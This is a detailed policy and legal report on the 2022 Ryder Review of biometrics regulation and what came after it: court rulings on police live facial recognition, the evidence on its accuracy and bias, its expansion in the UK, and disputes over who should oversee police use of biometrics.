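# Responses to the Ryder Review on biometrics and its influence on policy

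## What the Ryder Review and its companion report asked for in 2022

*The Ryder Review* (2022), by the barrister Matthew Ryder, is an independent legal review of the rules on biometric data in England and Wales. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that works on data, AI and society, commissioned it in January 2020 and published it on 29 June 2022. Ryder concluded that the rules were not fit for purpose and asked Parliament for a new statute. He wanted all use of live facial recognition in public to stop until that law was in place. The Institute published its own policy report on the same day, which went further.

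Biometric data is data measured from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprints, DNA, voice or way of walking. A phone that unlocks with its owner's face makes a one-to-one check against a single stored record. One-to-many identification compares one face with many stored faces to find out who the person is. Live facial recognition (LFR) does this in real time by scanning passers-by with cameras and comparing their faces with a watchlist, the set of face images of people the operator is looking for. Categorisation, which Ryder also calls classification, uses biometric data to sort people or infer traits such as age or emotion, without necessarily naming anyone.

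UK data protection law reserves its strictest safeguards for biometric data that an organisation processes to identify someone uniquely. Those safeguards may not apply when an organisation only categorises people, as when an employer uses software to score the faces and voices of job applicants. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reads the rule more broadly, but Ryder thought that reading could be challenged.

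### Why the review existed

Police use of LFR was the main prompt for the review. The Metropolitan Police used it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, and South Wales Police ran a pilot in 2017 and 2018, both without a statute written for the technology. In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report, *The work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator*, called for an independent review of the options for using and keeping biometric data. After six months without a reply from the government, the Institute decided to commission the review itself. The government replied in March 2021 and called the existing legal framework comprehensive, as Computer Weekly reported in *Urgent need for new laws to govern biometrics, legal review finds*. Ryder's review therefore answered a parliamentary committee's call, but the state had not commissioned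 it and no minister had a duty to respond.

Between September 2020 and February 2021, Ryder and his team interviewed 24 people, including regulators, Home Office ministers, officers from the Metropolitan and West Midlands forces, and representatives of the campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch. None of them thought the current framework was fit for purpose, but they disagreed widely about how to fix it.

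Ryder's case for acting early rests on the precedent of the UK's DNA database. In 2001, after police had solved a rape case with a DNA sample they should have destroyed, Parliament let forces collect DNA and fingerprints widely and keep them almost indefinitely. Within a few years the database was the largest in the world. It included people who had never been charged, some of them children, and young Black men were over-represented. Parliament rewrote the law only in 2012, after the UK had lost in the European Court of Human Rights. The parallel with LFR is inexact because the harm from the DNA database came from keeping data, whereas the LFR system that reached the courts automatically deleted unmatched faces. But the precedent shows how long a permissive rule can last once police have built their practice around it.

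### The Bridges ruling

That court case is the legal foundation of the review. Edward Bridges was in Cardiff twice, in December 2017 and March 2018, when South Wales Police was using LFR there. With Liberty's backing, he asked the courts whether the force had acted lawfully, as Deka Chambers's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable South Wales Police* (2020) recounts. The force's system extracted faces from a live camera feed, compared them with a watchlist and alerted an operator, usually a police officer, if it found a match, according to the court's media summary, quoted in barnoldlaw's *Biometrics and automated facial recognition* (2020). The Divisional Court found for the police at first instance. 5 Essex's *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition* (2020) described the case as the first in the world on police use of the technology.

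On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that result in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), allowing the appeal on three of five grounds. Deka Chambers, in *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), called this a narrow victory. *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful* (Tomlinson, 2020) sets out the three failings.

The most important point concerned privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a public authority interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". Besides a legal power to act, this requires rules that are accessible, let people foresee how officers will use the power, and guard against arbitrary use. In South Wales, the rules left too much to individual officers, who could decide where to deploy the cameras and whom to look for.

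The force had also failed to carry out a proper data protection impact assessment, which should examine a project's privacy risks before it begins. It had not met the public sector equality duty either, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. Ryder explains that to meet this duty, a force must check for itself whether software is biased rather than accept the supplier's word.

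The court did not ban LFR. It held that the police have a common-law power to use it, meaning a power that judges recognise without an Act of Parliament, but it found fault with the rules governing that power. Better rules could in principle fix the problem, though the court did not settle whether they had to come from Parliament or whether national guidance would be enough. Liberty criticised the ruling on a different ground. It told Ryder that the judges had found the intrusion small because they measured it one person at a time, when the real intrusion was on a whole crowd.

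Ryder asked every witness about the court's judgment on the South Wales deployments, and was surprised that some, including government ministers, believed the court had found them lawful. They confused having a power with using it lawfully, or assumed that because the force had not "broken" any particular law, it must have acted within the law. Ryder worried that the people who would help write any new framework had misunderstood what was wrong with the old one.

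### The ten recommendations

In plain words, Ryder's recommendations were these:

1. Parliament should urgently pass a statute on biometrics that does not depend on any one technology. It should lay down what public and private bodies must do before they use biometric technology on members of the public.
2. The statute should cover categorisation as well as identification.
3. The statute should require codes of practice for particular sectors or technologies, with detailed duties in each.
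4. The government should publish a legally binding code on LFR as soon as possible. Police need a code of their own, but private users and data sharing between police and companies need rules too.
5. All users should suspend LFR in public until the statute and the LFR code are in place.
6. The new rules should add to existing duties under the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act, and should not replace them.
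7. A national Biometrics Ethics Board should have a statutory role in advising on public-sector uses.
8. The Board's advice should be public. An authority that decides to go ahead against it should publish its reasons within 14 days of that decision, and before deployment.
9. The government should consolidate oversight, make it clearer and fund it properly, with either an independent specialist regulator or a specialist commissioner inside the ICO.
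10. Someone should carry out further research on private-sector uses, including the sharing of data with public bodies.

The first and most important recommendation would require an organisation, before any test, pilot or full use, to publish an equality assessment and a privacy assessment, check the accuracy of its system, and work out whether the use was necessary and proportionate. A public body would also have to refer its plan to the Ethics Board. Ryder drew on evidence from the lawyers Robin Allen and Dee Masters, who argued that existing law lets people sue after someone has breached their rights but does too little to prevent the breach.

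Ryder wanted the codes to be enforceable and followed the model used in Scotland, where police must comply with the biometrics code and ignoring a notice from the Scottish commissioner is contempt of court. The body running an operation would have to seek the Ethics Board's advice but could decide not to follow it, because Ryder accepted that the final decision should stay with that body. His recommendations on oversight responded to a government plan to move the functions of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the independent office-holder who oversees police retention of DNA and fingerprints and promotes the surveillance camera code.

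Recommendation 10 is partly an admission that the review had less evidence on private uses of biometrics. Ryder had set out to give public and private uses equal attention, but companies engaged less with the review, most witnesses knew less about the private sector, and there was less research on it. He warned readers not to conclude that police uses mattered most. The gap is awkward for Recommendation 5, which would have stopped private LFR as well, in supermarkets for example, on evidence that came mostly from and about the public sector.

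### The reasoning for a suspension

Ryder supported Recommendation 5 by pointing to the range of groups already asking for a ban or a pause, including Liberty, Privacy International and a coalition of European rights groups, and to Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, which had restricted sales of facial recognition in 2020. He found their positions persuasive, and the outcome in Bridges strengthened his view. Unlike the Commons committee in 2018, he was unwilling to let existing pilots continue, because the South Wales deployments had been pilots and had still violated people's rights.

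Ryder asked for a moratorium on LFR until the law was ready, rather than a permanent ban. Liberty and Big Brother Watch had told him that no safeguards could remedy LFR's effects on human rights. He was persuaded that no use of LFR was compatible with rights at present, but he could not "exclude the possibility" of such a use under a proper legal framework.

"Not possible at present" goes further than the Court of Appeal's decision in Bridges, which found one force's arrangements unlawful during a particular pilot. By the time Ryder published, the College of Policing, which sets professional guidance for officers, had issued national guidance on LFR that took account of Bridges. Under that guidance, an officer of at least superintendent rank should authorise each deployment in writing. Ryder objected that forces were free to depart from it. That objection is a strong argument for the binding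 code in Recommendation 4, but a weaker one for the view that every deployment under the guidance would be unlawful, which the court did not decide in Bridges.

The scope of the suspension is also not entirely clear. In his summary, Ryder limits it to LFR "in public", but the heading of the full discussion uses "in any circumstance". Both wordings cover only live systems, so police could have kept using retrospective facial recognition, in which they search a stored image of an unknown person against a database of known faces.

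### Countermeasures

*Countermeasures* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022) combined Ryder's legal analysis with the Institute's own research on public opinion. That research centred on the Citizens' Biometrics Council, 50 members of the public who spent more than 60 hours in workshops over eight months of 2020. They heard from campaigners, regulators, companies and police technology specialists, and worked on a question they had framed themselves about what is or isn't acceptable in the use of biometrics. They asked for fuller legislation, an independent body with real authority, and minimum standards for the technology. In January 2022 the Institute brought some of them back to comment on its draft proposals.

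The Institute made four recommendations: a new Act covering identification and categorisation by public and private bodies; a national, independent and well-funded regulator to enforce it; that regulator's assessment of both the technology and its use; and a moratorium until the Act was passed. Much of this matches the Ryder Review, but the two differ in how much power the regulator would hold and how much the moratorium would stop.

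Under Ryder's scheme, the organisation that wants to use a system carries out its own proportionality analysis. He wanted some form of prior authorisation by a statutory body, "or at least prior consultation", but the Ethics Board he designed could only advise. The Institute wanted the regulator to judge proportionality. The regulator's approval would be required before any use by a public body, in a publicly accessible space, or that led to a significant decision about a person. Its worked example is a group of nine schools in North Ayrshire that began using facial recognition in lunch queues in October 2021. Families could choose whether to take part, and 97% agreed. The ICO made enquiries only after complaints about the system. With prior approval, the regulator would have checked first that the software worked and then whether paying for lunch justified collecting children's facial data.

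The regulator would also publish a register of public-sector uses of biometrics and set up an ombudsperson to take complaints from people affected, neither of which is among Ryder's ten recommendations.

The Institute's largest departure from the Ryder Review is its wider moratorium, which covers every biometric technology used for one-to-many identification in publicly accessible spaces. It also covers biometric categorisation in those spaces, the public sector and public services, which would include software that claims to read emotions. Ryder had considered a call from European data protection bodies to ban some kinds of categorisation, but declined to adopt it because he had not received enough evidence.

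The Institute's public research supports a new law much more clearly than it supports a pause. The Council did not call for sweeping bans. In the Institute's 2019 survey of 4,109 adults, 55% wanted the government to limit police facial recognition to specific circumstances, but 65% disagreed with banning it from policing. A temporary halt is milder than a ban, though, and half of respondents agreed that companies should not sell the technology to police until there had been more public consultation. With safeguards in place, 50% of white respondents would permit day-to-day police use, compared with 34% of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents.

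### The responses on publication

The government first responded through the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A spokesperson welcomed the work, said UK law already had "very strict requirements" on biometric data, and promised to consider the ten recommendations "in due course", according to the BBC's *New biometrics laws urgently needed, review finds*. The department gave no date and neither accepted nor rejected any of them.

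The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* (2022), quoted two office-holders. Fraser Sampson, the Commissioner, said that public trust needed a comprehensive, consistent and coherent framework, and that this framework would have to be much clearer if the authorities meant to rely on the public's implied consent. Baroness Hamwee, who chaired the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, said that ethics, transparency and proportionality were "mere words" without a regulatory framework that had a sound basis in legislation. Her committee had reported in March 2022 that the law did not sufficiently govern new police technology. Since the Institute chose whom to quote, the two office-holders' support is weak evidence of wider opinion in Parliament or the police.

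There were three positions. The first, held by Ryder and the Institute, was that use should pause until there is a law. The second was to legislate but keep using the technology in the meantime. Sampson and Hamwee came closest to this in their statements, as both asked for clearer rules and neither mentioned a suspension. Tony Porter, a former Surveillance Camera Commissioner, objected to a pause. The third position was that existing law is enough. Kit Malthouse, the policing minister, had argued a version of this to Hamwee's committee in January 2022. Computer Weekly reported him as saying that the courts should test new police technology because new legislation could "stifle innovation". Yet when Ryder interviewed him for the review, Malthouse had spoken of the need for a legal framework that would put the lawfulness of police use beyond doubt.

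## Whether police should have paused live facial recognition

Police did not follow Recommendation 5. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) used LFR again in July 2022, within weeks of the review's publication, and by June 2026 fourteen forces in England and Wales had used it. People disagreed about two questions that call for different evidence: whether LFR catches enough offenders to justify scanning everyone else, and whether police should have to wait for Parliament to legislate, which could take years.

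### The case for a pause

Big Brother Watch called on Parliament to prohibit LFR in a February 2026 submission to the Home Office's consultation on a new law. People in Britain do not have to identify themselves to the police unless an officer suspects them of a crime. The group argues that LFR removes this protection because it checks the identity of everyone who walks past a camera. It concludes that such scanning can never be a proportionate interference with human rights. At a minimum, it wants the UK to match the EU's AI Act, which generally prohibits real-time identification of people in public.

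"Identity check" slightly overstates what the Met's system does. As the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe it in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match the watchlist and blurs their face on the officers' screen. Police learn that an unmatched passer-by is not on the list, but not who the person is. The group's point about suspicion still holds, since the camera processes the faces of thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

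Big Brother Watch also distrusts pilots because it has seen police forces introduce a technology as a trial and then keep it. In February 2026, it thought the fixed cameras being trialled in Croydon, south London, would become permanent. That June, the Met announced similar cameras for the West End and Soho, as SC Media reported in *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

The submission cites the Ryder Review as one of several studies that found the law unfit for purpose, but a prohibition goes beyond what Ryder recommended. The group's more immediate demands are closer to his recommendations. In December 2025 its director, Silkie Carlo, said that a government serious about consulting would halt police use until the consultation had finished, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In June 2026 the group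 asked the Met to stop until Parliament had legislated, which is effectively the same as Recommendation 5.

Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) argues that helping to prevent crime is not enough to justify LFR under Article 8, which lets police interfere with private life only where this is necessary in a democratic society. It cites *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 case in which the European Court of Human Rights said that LFR needs the highest level of justification. On this view, the number of arrests alone would not justify LFR, because police would also have to show that they could not have found the same people by less intrusive means.

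Liberty had told Ryder that no safeguards would be enough. By 2026 it had moved closer to his position, supporting a ban with exceptions for serious need, each subject to independent authorisation. Computer Weekly reported that when the consultation opened, Liberty asked the government to halt the expansion of police facial recognition in the meantime, a milder demand than suspending its use.

Other bodies had also asked for a stop. According to Big Brother Watch, the Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a moratorium in 2019, a cross-party group of MPs and peers called for a stop in 2023, and four local councils did so in symbolic motions. In October 2022 a University of Cambridge audit of police trials called for a ban on police use in public spaces. Biometric Update's *Minimum ethical and legal standards urged for UK facial recognition* reports that the auditor, judging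 by available meeting notes, found no independent experts in human rights or data protection on the ethics body overseeing South Wales Police's trials. The force had not asked the public for its views before the trials.

### The case against

Tony Porter, the former Surveillance Camera Commissioner, answered Recommendation 5 directly within a week of publication. He was by then chief privacy officer at Corsight AI, a facial recognition company that a suspension could have hurt. *‘Unethical’ not to use LFR as a force for good* (Jacques, 2022) reports that Porter called the review well balanced and welcomed its call for a new legal framework. He agreed that using LFR badly was unethical, but thought it equally unethical to withhold a tool that could save lives, protect children from traffickers and relieve stretched police forces. He said legislation could take years, whereas the government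 could put a strong existing regulator in charge "tomorrow".

Events have supported Porter's point about time. Parliament had still not passed a statute by early December 2026, so a suspension that began in June 2022 would still have been in force after almost four and a half years. Supporters of a pause can answer that ministers had little reason to hurry while police were free to use the technology, and that a suspension would have given them one, though this can no longer be tested.

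Porter's evidence from abroad has held up less well. He noted that Washington, Virginia and New York were retracting their prohibitions and that the draft EU AI Act recognised many circumstances in which LFR should be used. The final Act kept some exceptions but made prohibition the general rule. He also called the evidence of LFR's benefits compelling without giving a figure.

The Met, South Wales Police and the National Police Chiefs' Council are not known to have replied directly to the review, so the police case has to come from later statements. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's Commissioner, argued in June 2026 that policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). That is a reason for police to want live facial recognition, but it doesn't explain why they should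 have it before Parliament has set the rules.

*Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Gikay, 2023) discusses at length whether police should have paused live facial recognition (LFR). Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University London, argues for incremental regulation, in which government adjusts existing rules in response to evidence of actual harm. He accepts that the law had gaps, and he wants national rules on watchlists and limits on where, when and in what circumstances police may use LFR, including restrictions at political demonstrations. But he thinks ministers could make these changes through secondary legislation, or forces through their own policies, without a new Act.

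Gikay bases his case for the benefits partly on a Cardiff University study of 11 South Wales Police deployments in 2017 and 2018, which concluded that live facial recognition could help police identify people they would otherwise have missed. He also describes a 2018 deployment at a public event where the force identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. On harm, he notes that the well-known wrongful arrests in the United States followed searches of stored images, not live scanning, and that nobody had reported an alarming case in the UK.

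Gikay's descriptions of the suspension vary. His 2023 article says that critics want "a moratorium on the use of LFR or its complete prohibition", with a footnote citing Ryder and then the Cambridge audit. The footnote is accurate if Ryder is the source for the moratorium and the audit is the source for the prohibition. However, his response to the Home Office consultation (Gikay, 2026) wrongly lists the Ryder Review as a call for a blanket prohibition, separately from the works that wanted a moratorium. Ryder asked only for a temporary halt. Tech Monitor made a different error in its report on the review, attributing the Ada Lovelace Institute's call for a wider moratorium on one-to-many systems to Ryder.

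Gikay's mistake means that his case against prohibition only partly answers Recommendation 5, since a suspension would not have permanently given up LFR's benefits. His claim that better rules did not need an Act of Parliament is the more serious challenge, because if he is right, police had no reason to wait for one.

### How use grew

When the review came out, LFR was still rare. Gikay counted nine completed Met deployments between February 2020 and July 2022, which led to nine arrests or other disposals. South Wales Police had recorded 15 arrests from 13 deployments in 2017. The later figures below cover uneven periods and count different things, so they do not form a continuous annual series. A dash means the source gives no figure.

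| Period | Where | Scale of use | Arrests | False alerts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 to July 2022 | London | 9 deployments | 9, including other disposals | – | Gikay |
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | London | – | – | 1 per 33,435 faces (2.1% of alerts) | Holgate and Farbey |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | London | 453 alerts | – | 0 | Holgate and Farbey |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | London | – | – | 12 | Holgate and Farbey |
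| October 2025 to March 2026 | Croydon pilot | More than 470,000 people | 173 | – | SC Media |

Liberty says that the Met doubled its deployments in 2025. Use also spread well beyond London and South Wales. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* lists forces including Essex, Suffolk, Greater Manchester and North Wales, and attributes much of the growth to a government initiative that followed the riots of summer 2024. British Transport Police began using LFR at London stations in February 2026. Essex Police, however, paused its use that March, according to a Big Brother Watch press release.

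The government paid for part of this expansion. In 2025 the Home Secretary promised ten LFR vans to seven forces. In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, ministers announced 40 more, which would have increased the number fivefold. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, instead refers to £11 million to triple the number of vans. It gives no starting figure, so it is unclear whether the government had scaled back the plan or was counting from a different base.

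Fixed cameras were a larger change than the vans. In Croydon the Met mounted cameras on street furniture such as lampposts and monitored them remotely, with officers nearby to stop anyone who matched. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported that the Met planned to bring the method to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and that critics accused it of "rushing ahead" without regulation. By August there were plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street and a trial on the London Underground, and Big Brother Watch responded to both. The Oxford Street cameras were due to start in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

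Gikay wrote in 2023 that police could not lawfully set up a lasting network of cameras in public places, ready to switch on at will, because the courts could find it disproportionate. He had in mind cameras that officers put up for an operation and then took down. The Croydon cameras were on trial for six months, and the Met plans permanent ones for Oxford Street, which undercuts one of his reassurances. No court has yet ruled on whether permanent cameras are proportionate, so his prediction may still prove right.

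### The Croydon pilot

The Home Office says police made 173 arrests during the Croydon pilot, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Those arrested included people wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. It also says the Met reported that overall crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls were 21% lower.

The arrests are the firmer evidence. Police made about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed the cameras, and at least one led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. But not every arrest leads to a conviction, and the total does not show how many of these people police would have found without the cameras. Liberty's test of necessity depends on that number.

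The fall in crime is much harder to interpret. A year-on-year comparison shows that crime was lower during the pilot than before it, but cannot show that the cameras caused the fall. Crime may have been falling across London, or the extra officers on the street may have deterred offenders regardless of facial recognition. Some offending may have moved to nearby streets. If the Met chose Croydon because its crime was unusually high, some fall was likely anyway, since exceptional years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A better test would compare Croydon over the same months with similar town centres that had no cameras, and ideally with some that had the extra officers but not the software.

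The Home Office's figures for the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival raise a different question about proportionality. Police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or the rules on notifying police of their details. Officers therefore stopped more than eleven people for every breach they found. Some people will think this is justified to supervise this group, but it is a broader use of LFR than the search for wanted suspects that police usually cite to justify the technology.

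### Accuracy and bias

Live facial recognition software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers when the score passes a set threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but makes the system more likely to miss someone on the watchlist.

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software used by the Met and South Wales Police. Its researchers collected footage alongside five real deployments in London and Cardiff and analysed it afterwards. With a match threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the software wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. With a watchlist of 1,000, the rate fell to about one in 60,000. The Met's watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held about 10,000 to 17,000 names.

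There were fewer false alerts on the street than the test suggested. Holgate and Farbey record one for every 33,435 faces in the first eight months or so of 2024. At that rate a crowd the size of Croydon's would produce about 14 false alerts, compared with 78 at the NPL's rate for the longer list. The Met raised its threshold to 0.62 and then to 0.64 in July 2024. None of the 453 alerts between 11 September and the end of that year was false, although nine or ten would have been at the earlier rate. Errors had become rare but had not stopped, with twelve false alerts in the first nine months of 2025. In four of those cases officers did not approach the person.

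The evidence on race and sex is reassuring but not conclusive. The NPL found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups, but Gikay, citing the same study, adds that the software did worst on Black women's faces. That difference could still be real, because when errors are this rare, a very large number of faces must be tested to distinguish a real difference from chance. Testing the software also cannot show whether police put their cameras more often in areas with large Black communities, which is another of the campaigners' concerns.

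The NPL's later results concern a different algorithm, which police use for retrospective searches. The government published those tests in December 2025 alongside the consultation, and Liberty counted them among a series of "disturbing revelations" about racial bias. The Home Office has since tested a replacement, which it describes as highly accurate and without bias, and forces can adopt it from 2027. The NPL's findings are a strong argument for testing police software before anyone uses it, but they are not evidence about LFR, the only kind of facial recognition that Recommendation 5 covered.

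### The Thompson and Carlo case

On 23 February 2024, an LFR camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. Police did not arrest him, but the episode weakens Gikay's 2023 observation that the UK had seen no abusive encounters after a false match.

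Thompson and Silkie Carlo brought a claim against the Met in May 2024, arguing that its policy put too few limits on whom officers could look for and where. The Met was already reviewing that policy, and it accepted that parts were unclear and could seem more permissive than it intended. It issued a new policy on 11 September 2024. The claimants then withdrew their challenge to the old policy under a settlement that included a payment to Thompson, and challenged the new one.

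Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They had to decide whether the rules left too much discretion to individual officers, the question on which South Wales Police had lost in Bridges. Under the new policy, the Met may use LFR only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the level of crime, or the rate at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for that police district. A senior officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate.

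The claimants replied that these limits excluded very little. Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, calculated for them that the hotspot rules would allow cameras in 85% of the Met's area, or 62% on a revised calculation. The judges refused to admit his reports, saying that he had examined only one part of the policy and that a power can cover a wide area without being arbitrary. They called the policy "a long way from Bridges" and held that its rules on purpose, watchlist and location together constrained officers.

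Rowley welcomed the ruling as a victory for public safety, according to Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026). But the judges were not deciding whether LFR is a good idea. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants did not argue that LFR is unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate, or make a claim under the public sector equality duty. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) considers that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

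The result is mixed for Ryder's view that no use of LFR was compatible with human rights at the time. The judges ruled on a policy that the Met wrote more than two years after his review. No court ruled on the policy in force when the camera matched Thompson, and the Met's own doubts about that policy's wording give Ryder some support. But the judges found that a police force could meet the "in accordance with the law" test by publishing better rules of its own, without a new Act. That supports Gikay and weakens the legal argument for making police wait for Parliament. Proportionality does not obviously help Ryder either, because the Court of Appeal in Bridges had rejected that part of the challenge and described the effect on a passer-by as negligible.

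The ruling covers only the Met's policy, and it may not be final. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo said that the claimants would appeal to try to limit LFR to the most serious cases.

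## Who should oversee police use of biometrics

The High Court accepted in 2026 that a police force could write its own rules for LFR, but someone still has to check that officers follow them. In 2022 it was unclear whose job that was. Ryder heard that forces did not know whom to ask for advice on using biometrics lawfully. The ICO, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the police had all issued guidance on LFR, and some of the bodies writing such guidance disagreed about what the Bridges judgment meant. He recommended a statutory Biometrics Ethics Board to advise public bodies publicly, and a specialist regulator with enough money, staff and expertise (recommendations 7 to 9). By December 2026 neither existed, though the Home Office had announced a version of the regulator.

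### What the Commissioner could do in 2022

The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which ended the almost unlimited keeping of DNA, created two commissioners. One oversaw police retention of DNA and fingerprints, and the other promoted a code of practice on surveillance cameras. The government merged the posts in 2021, and Fraser Sampson held the combined office when Ryder reported. He later listed its duties in evidence to a committee of MPs (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2023).

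The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner ruled on police applications to keep a person's DNA profile or fingerprints. He also reviewed national security determinations, in which police decide to keep such material on national security grounds. More than 100 of these reached him each month, according to his *Professor Sampson praises government on a 'decent job'* (2022). But in policing, "biometrics" legally meant only DNA and fingerprints, not faces, irises or gait, although the rules for schools used a wider definition.

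LFR therefore came under the Commissioner's surveillance camera role, in which his powers were weakest. He could encourage police and local authorities to comply with the code, review how well it was working and advise ministers on changing it, but he could not order a force to switch its cameras off.

In late 2021 the government consulted on moving several of the Commissioner's functions to the ICO. Sampson and others objected, and on 17 June 2022 ministers dropped the plan for the DNA and fingerprint functions. They said they would explore giving some of these to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the judicial body that oversees powers such as covert surveillance. Sampson thought this made far more sense, because the two commissioners' jobs were almost identical in kind.

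Ryder's review came out twelve days later and still described the move to the ICO as possible. Part of his concern in Recommendation 9 was therefore out of date when he published it, and the review cannot be credited with the change. The rest of his concern still applied, because ministers also wanted to remove what they called "duplication" between the ICO and the camera role and had not said who would oversee facial recognition afterwards.

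### What the DPDI Bill would have abolished

Ministers gave their answer in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the DPDI Bill), which they introduced in July 2022 and replaced with a second version in March 2023. Most of the bill dealt with data protection in general, but two clauses of the second version would have ended the Commissioner's office. Clause 104 would have abolished the biometrics post and moved its casework to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Clause 105 would have repealed the government's duty to publish a surveillance camera code and the requirement for a commissioner to oversee it. The bill would also have replaced the ICO with a new Information Commission, but without giving it the camera work.

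| Function in 2022 | Under the bill |
|---|---|
| Deciding police applications to keep DNA profiles and fingerprints | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| Reviewing national security determinations | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| Visiting forces to review how they keep and use biometrics | No new home |
| Publishing the surveillance camera code | Duty repealed |
| Encouraging compliance with the code and advising ministers on it | Abolished with the code |
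| Setting standards for buying and using surveillance cameras | No new home |
| Reporting to Parliament, through the Home Secretary, on all of this | Duty repealed |

The government argued that oversight had become too complicated and that police use of cameras in public was a data protection matter, which the general data protection regime could regulate without an extra commissioner. This argument has some merit, because Ryder had also complained about overlapping bodies, and the ICO could enforce the law it oversaw, whereas the Commissioner could only encourage compliance with the camera code. Defenders of the bill also argued that much of the Commissioner's camera work was not set out in the 2012 Act, so there was no statutory function to transfer.

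Sampson did not dispute the transfer of casework, but he objected to the loss of the other functions, for which he knew of no "meaningful plan". The Home Office had suggested informally that other bodies, such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission, might take on some of the work. He replied that no organisation could say whether it was ready for these duties, because nobody had written them down.

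Sampson's main example was Chinese surveillance equipment. In November 2022 ministers told departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the makers were subject to China's National Intelligence Law, and he believed his office had been instrumental in that progress. This is good evidence that camera oversight involves more than data protection, but weaker evidence for keeping a biometrics commissioner. The instruction followed a review by the Government Security Group, and a security body could presumably have carried on the work.

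In Sampson's view, the bill would also have put Police Scotland's use of cameras beyond the reach of Scotland's biometrics commissioner. The bill treated police cameras as a data protection matter, and data protection is the responsibility of the UK Parliament.

### The gaps that Fussey and Webster found

Sampson commissioned two professors, Pete Fussey and William Webster, to write an independent analysis of what the bill would leave undone. He attached their interim findings to his evidence to MPs in May 2023, and the Centre for Research into Information, Surveillance and Privacy (CRISP) published the full report later that year.

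Fussey and Webster found several gaps. Nobody would continue working to raise standards among the makers, sellers and users of surveillance cameras. Automatic number plate recognition, a network they expected to record about 100 million readings a day from 2024, would lose the source of its independent advisory group. Nobody would update the Commissioner's guidance to police on facial recognition, which the National Police Chiefs' Council had incorporated into its own. Parliament would no longer receive an annual report. The new Information Commission would also have to respond to priorities set by a minister, which they thought might weaken trust in its independence.

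They also thought the bill would fail in its aim of simplifying oversight. It would have put DNA and fingerprints under a judicial body while leaving face and voice biometrics to other bodies that nobody had identified. Police forces would have found it harder to get advice on facial recognition. Some might then have gone ahead without advice and ended up in court, while others might have given up lawful uses out of caution.

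They pointed out that the Home Secretary had amended the surveillance camera code after the Court of Appeal's ruling in Bridges, so the bill would have repealed part of the government's response to that case. A police force defending its use of live facial recognition would have had fewer published national rules to cite.

Sampson had commissioned the report on the abolition of his own office, and its interim findings rely on unnamed interviewees, so their praise for the office's work calls for some caution. The list of missing functions is more reliable because anyone could check it against the bill. The two professors did not insist on keeping the office. Their interviewees suggested that moving the camera code to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner as well would close most of the gaps, giving ministers the simplicity they wanted without losing the functions. By this stage the main issue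 was whether anyone would do the Commissioner's work at all.

### The Scottish model

Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, welcomed the Ryder Review when it came out and noted its favourable comments on Scotland's framework (*Commissioner welcomes independent biometrics review in England and Wales*). In November 2022 the Scottish Parliament approved his statutory code of practice. The commissioner's *UK Data Protection & Digital Information (No.2) Bill* contrasts this with the "worrying vacuum" predicted for England and Wales in the CRISP report.

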